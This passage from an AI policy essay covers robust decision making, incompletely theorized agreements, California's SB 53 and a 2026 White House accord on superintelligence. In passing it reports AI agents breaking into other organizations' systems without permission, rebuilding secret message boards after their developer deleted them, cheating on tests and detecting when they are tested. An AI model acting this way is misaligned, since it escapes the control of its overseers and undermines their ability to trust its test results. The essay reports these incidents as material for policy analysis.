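Adopting only the reporting duty is the one option that every adviser prefers to doing nothing. But if the third adviser is right, it leaves an expected loss of 24.01, compared with 13.01 if the senator adopts both policies. The difference of 11 units is the option's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best choice for that future. Adopting both policies has a regret of 0.96 if the first adviser is right and none if either of the others is. It is probably the more robust choice, although the first adviser objects to it. A senator who required unanimity would be giving more weight to a possible waste of 0.96 units than to a possible loss of 11.

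The first adviser might also accept the rule if it took effect only after a warning sign, such as an AI agent copying itself to another company's computers. Suppose a warning comes before every catastrophe, and false alarms are as common as real ones. The chance of a warning is then 2p, so the rule's expected cost falls from 1 to 2p, while its expected saving stays at 50p. The saving is now larger than the cost however likely an adviser thinks a catastrophe is, because an adviser who thinks one is unlikely also expects the rule to take effect rarely.

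This solution depends on how reliable the warning is. If false alarms occurred 10% of the time no matter how dangerous AI was, the first adviser would expect to lose about 0.1 units to avoid losing 0.05, and would object again. If half of all catastrophes came without warning, the third adviser would expect a net benefit of only 7.2 units from the conditional rule, compared with 14 from a rule that applied immediately. Alaga and Schuett's plan for coordinated pausing has the same strength and weakness, because it also relies on tests to detect the danger in time.

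The example also assumes that the advisers agree on how much harm a catastrophe would do and how well each policy works, but in practice they may dispute both. Somebody must also choose which futures to test and what counts as tolerable, and a lobbyist could try to influence those choices as easily as they could try to influence a forecast. Still, robust decision making shows people which assumption they disagree about, while an average of 11.7% hides their disagreement entirely.

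### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

The three advisers could support the reporting duty without agreeing about the danger. This is an incompletely theorized agreement, a term the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced for judges who agree on a ruling but not on the theory behind it. Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap*, when researchers were arguing about whether to focus on present harms, such as biased software, or on the long-term dangers of much more capable systems.

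According to Stix and Maas, such an agreement makes sense when two conditions hold. The underlying dispute must be intractable, either because nobody can resolve it soon or because there isn't time to reason it through. People must also urgently need to solve a practical problem they share. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different philosophies wrote together.

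They also compare two groups of scientists. In the early 2000s, nanotechnology researchers argued in public about what their field could achieve, and missed a chance to involve politicians in developing it responsibly. In the 1950s and 1960s, physicists and social scientists who opposed defences against ballistic missiles kept to a few concrete goals and built links with officials and Soviet scientists. Their work helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Two cases can't prove that unity was the cause, and the superpowers had their own reasons to sign the treaty. But a senator will probably take one request from two rival groups more seriously than two conflicting requests.

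Stix and Maas suggest norms for publishing research that criminals could misuse, limits on military AI, and policies against disinformation and hidden manipulation. Rules against AI systems that secretly steer what people believe could be supported both by people worried about today's elections and by people worried about a future government using AI to make its values permanent. Such rules may also stay useful for longer, because they don't depend on a forecast of how capable AI will become.

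Stix and Maas are frank about three weaknesses:

- The agreement may break down suddenly, because nobody has worked out how far it extends.
- It may end a debate too early. If the two sides had kept talking, they might both have come to prefer another policy.
- It may settle on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", that commits nobody to anything.

They consider the third outcome the worst, because people stop arguing about principles but still don't get a policy. They also admit that calling the problem urgent and the debate intractable takes a side, since some people would dispute both.

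### What two rival camps agreed on in 2025

Two widely read essays from April 2025 take opposite views of AI's future. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes AI systems that automate AI research and quickly become superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did.

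That July, several of them attended a workshop whose participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and failed to find any. In November the two groups published a joint article, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed on the following policies:

- Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should evaluate models both during and after training.
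- Whistleblowers and outside researchers need better legal protection.
- Governments should build up their own technical expertise.
- Today's AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons.
- Governments should watch for rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret.

Their reasons differ. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen fear that a secret "intelligence explosion" could produce a superintelligence before anyone outside the company knew. Kapoor and Narayanan think real-world bottlenecks would probably prevent such an explosion, but they agree that fast progress in secret would be dangerous and that openness is useful anyway. This agreement is much like the one on the reporting duty in the senator's example.

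Nothing on their list would slow AI down or let a government block a release. The two sides remain far apart on stronger measures. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, disputes six of the other side's theses, including that people can make AI safe enough by controlling it without aligning it, and that governments should not prepare for risks that aren't immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor devote a section of a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, to why a middle ground is hard to find. They are probably right about the theories, since neither side would believe a forecast halfway between the two.

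In the joint article, both sides also predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction already looks too cautious. A year after they published it, Claude did much of the work of proving the Riemann hypothesis, though a mathematician guided the approach. The two sides disagree about nearly everything in the long run, but they seem to have made the same mistake about the next three years. Their policies still make sense, since independent audits are at least as useful if AI advances faster than either side expected.

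### Rules that fix a result and rules that fix a method

People who agree that a rule is necessary may still disagree about how to reach its goal. A result-based rule sets the goal and lets each developer choose how to meet it. For example, it might require that a developer's security withstand a skilled team of hackers hired to try to steal the model weights. A method-based rule would require the developer to keep the weights on computers with no internet connection.

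The first kind leaves much more room for differing approaches. One company could isolate its computers, another could split the weights among several locations, and a third could invent a better defence that no regulator had thought of. If one of these defences turned out to have a flaw, the others might still hold. Result-based rules are therefore a good answer to Romano's worry about shared mistakes, as long as the regulator can measure the result.

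That is often difficult for AI. Suppose a law allowed a model to cheat in no more than 5% of runs on a test like Gray Swan's. Grok 4.7 would clearly fail, whatever methods its developer used. But Claude Opus 5.5's true cheating rate could plausibly be above or below 5%, so 25 scenarios would not be enough to tell whether it complied.

Rare failures are much harder to measure. To be 95% sure that a model fails less than once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 independent runs without a failure, because a model that fails once in 10,000 runs would still pass that test about 5% of the time (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even then, this holds only if the model behaves the same way in use as in tests, and some models now show signs of detecting tests.

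A method-based rule is better when the right method is known and the result is hard to observe. For example, requiring a second sensor on a plane is better than counting crashes to find out whether the plane needs one. Method-based rules also cost a small company less, because it can follow a checklist without first paying for a study to prove that its own idea works.

A regulator that can neither measure the result nor name the right method can instead require each company to write, publish and follow its own safety plan. The scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer call this management-based regulation. Such a rule is easy to pass because it is compatible with almost any opinion about AI, but a company with a poor plan can still fully comply.

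### What California's SB 53 requires

California mostly chose this third kind of rule. In 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. In September 2025 he signed its successor, SB 53, which Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes as the first American law on frontier AI safety. The law took effect in January 2026.

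California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 used the same figures.

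These duties apply to every large frontier developer:

- It publishes a safety framework covering ten topics, follows it and reviews it every year.
- It summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new frontier model.
- It regularly sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.
- It reports critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.
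- It makes no materially false statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance.

The California Legislature's analysis of the bill adds stronger protection for employees who report safety violations.

Each developer decides in its framework which capabilities would be dangerous, how to test for them, what to do if it finds them and how to use outside evaluators. It can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zuckerberg and Amodei can thus both comply without changing their minds about AI. But a developer that sees little danger can set its thresholds so high that no model ever reaches them. Anyone who read the framework could see this, but the law wouldn't stop the developer from releasing its models.

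SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents is narrow. It covers a loss of control over a model only if that loss causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack might still qualify under another clause, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that demonstrably increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their secret message boards after the company deleted them, but its lawyers could argue that this did not make a catastrophe more likely. The law probably needs a broader definition, because it is unclear whether the current one covers an accident as instructive as this one.

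Other developers may also learn little from the reports. California's Office of Emergency Services keeps them confidential and will publish only anonymized, combined information once a year, starting in January 2027. Secrecy makes sense for an unrepaired security flaw, but companies won't learn how to avoid each other's failures from a count of incidents.

The law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer may prove wrong, so a state department must recommend every year whether to update them. Without this review, more efficient training could leave the threshold of 10²⁶ operations out of date.

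### The White House Accord

Zuckerberg and Amodei both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence less than three weeks after they disagreed in public about slowing down. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. The other company leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI, and Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

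webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again.
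4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The promise about hacking came in response to real incidents. According to Mascellino, Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission.

The Accord sets a common structure for oversight but leaves almost everything else to each company, including its controls, its choice of auditor and how much risk it accepts. Its opening states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to what Zuckerberg had argued two weeks earlier. Outside evaluators had been the first step in Amodei's plan, so both men could find their own views in the document. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) noted that the companies had agreed despite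 differing over the scale of the risks.

The Accord is an incompletely theorized agreement, with the weaknesses Stix and Maas predicted. The signatories promise "robust" controls, but the Accord does not define the word. They also disagree about what they agreed to. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed that the Accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Zuckerberg also called it a start. The text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, which lets both sides postpone the argument.

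In December the agreement became more specific. Government officials met the six companies, which promised to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also promised minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies will only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

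The dates are an improvement, since anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, but that check won't show whether the auditor is any good. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would profit from stricter requirements, but the question is fair. Six companies that choose their own auditors could end up with six different standards for passing. Because the auditors report to each company's own board, outsiders may never be able to compare them.

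Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. It adds almost no burden for a company that already meant to hire an auditor. If another company breaks its promise, the government can embarrass that company but cannot use the Accord to fine it.

### Two ways of recording disagreement

Rules are easier to write if lawmakers know exactly what experts dispute. The International AI Safety Report, led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is an attempt to set this out. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the first edition as the work of 96 experts, with a panel nominated by 30 countries and several international organizations. A second edition followed in February 2026.

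The report gives governments a common summary of the evidence and leaves the choice of policy to them. It also notes where experts disagree. For example, the first edition said that some experts consider a loss of control over AI implausible, some think it likely, and others think its likelihood is modest but that it deserves attention because it would be so severe.

Reporting only the range is honest but of limited use to the senator with three advisers, who already knows that they disagree. It would help more to know how many experts hold each view and which evidence divides them. A range of 0.1% to 30% could mean two equal camps, or a hundred experts near 0.1% and one at 30%.

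Bommasani argues that the report gathers evidence well but that no institution yet forms a scientific consensus on AI policy. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to try to form one, using lessons from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC's authors meet repeatedly and argue until they agree, rather than voting. If they can't agree, they describe the alternative interpretations. They express uncertainty in standard terms with numerical definitions, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66%. The panel also attaches comments from dissenting authors and reviewers.

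Published dissents would be valuable for AI, because later readers could see who had been right and why. The rest of the method may transfer less well. The IPCC publishes a full assessment only about every five to seven years, and climate scientists could rely on decades of measurements. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS also depends heavily on AI companies for money and attendance. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this, but the history of the heart drugs suggests that an industry can influence a field even when no individual has a conflict that such rules would catch.

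In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires a committee that advises the executive branch to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work it has to do. Its meetings are normally open to the public, and neither special interests nor the official who appointed the committee may improperly influence its advice. Members may disagree, and the official they advise does not have to follow their advice.

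The Act doesn't define balance, and judges have struggled to apply it. In 1989 a federal appeals court heard a case about a food safety committee that, according to consumer groups, had no consumer advocates. One judge thought the committee was balanced enough, another thought courts had no standard for deciding, and the third thought the committee broke the law. The balance of an AI committee would be at least as hard to judge, especially since an expert's profession is a poor guide to their forecasts.

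The Act also exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials from having to be balanced. This exemption probably covers the task force that negotiated the Accord's deadlines, if it has no outside members. Such a task force can still hear from six companies and nobody else.

### State experiments or one national rule

In 1932 Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Supporters of state AI laws similarly argue that if nobody knows the best rule, several states should try different ones, and Congress can later copy whichever works. A bad state law is also easier to repeal than a bad national one. FPF's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states while there is no comprehensive federal framework.

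States can learn from each other how to write and run AI rules. California will find out whether its office can handle incident reports and whether companies exploit the law's definitions, and other states can avoid its mistakes. States can learn much less from each other about whether the rules improve safety. Frontier developers sell the same models everywhere, so if SB 53 makes OpenAI more careful, people in Texas benefit as much as people in California, and comparing the two states won't show whether the law helped. State experiments with AI rules also fail Brandeis's condition that they not put the rest of the country at risk, because a model from a state with weak rules could harm people in all the others.

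Supporters of one national rule also argue that a company should not have to follow fifty different laws, and that the strictest state should not set the rules for the whole country. Differences between state laws do less harm when the laws require disclosures or results than when they dictate methods. California allows 15 days to report most incidents, while New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. A developer can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, although it may have to fill in two forms. It would have a much bigger problem if two states required different monitoring methods.

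The case for a national rule is strongest for powers that no state can use well alone, such as blocking a dangerous model throughout the country or examining classified evidence about cyberattacks. It is weakest when Congress would cancel state laws and put little in their place, since the country would have neither a common standard nor state experiments. Whether a proposed federal law improves on what it replaces depends on its text, and some of the relevant text is secret. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained that Congress was considering rules for frontier AI without full access to the administration's framework for reviewing models.

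Both sides could get much of what they want from a national minimum that states may exceed, as Amodei proposes. It would not satisfy companies that want a single set of rules, but Congress could reduce their costs by making one report count everywhere. SB 53 already lets a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if California's Office of Emergency Services decides that the federal rule is at least equivalent.
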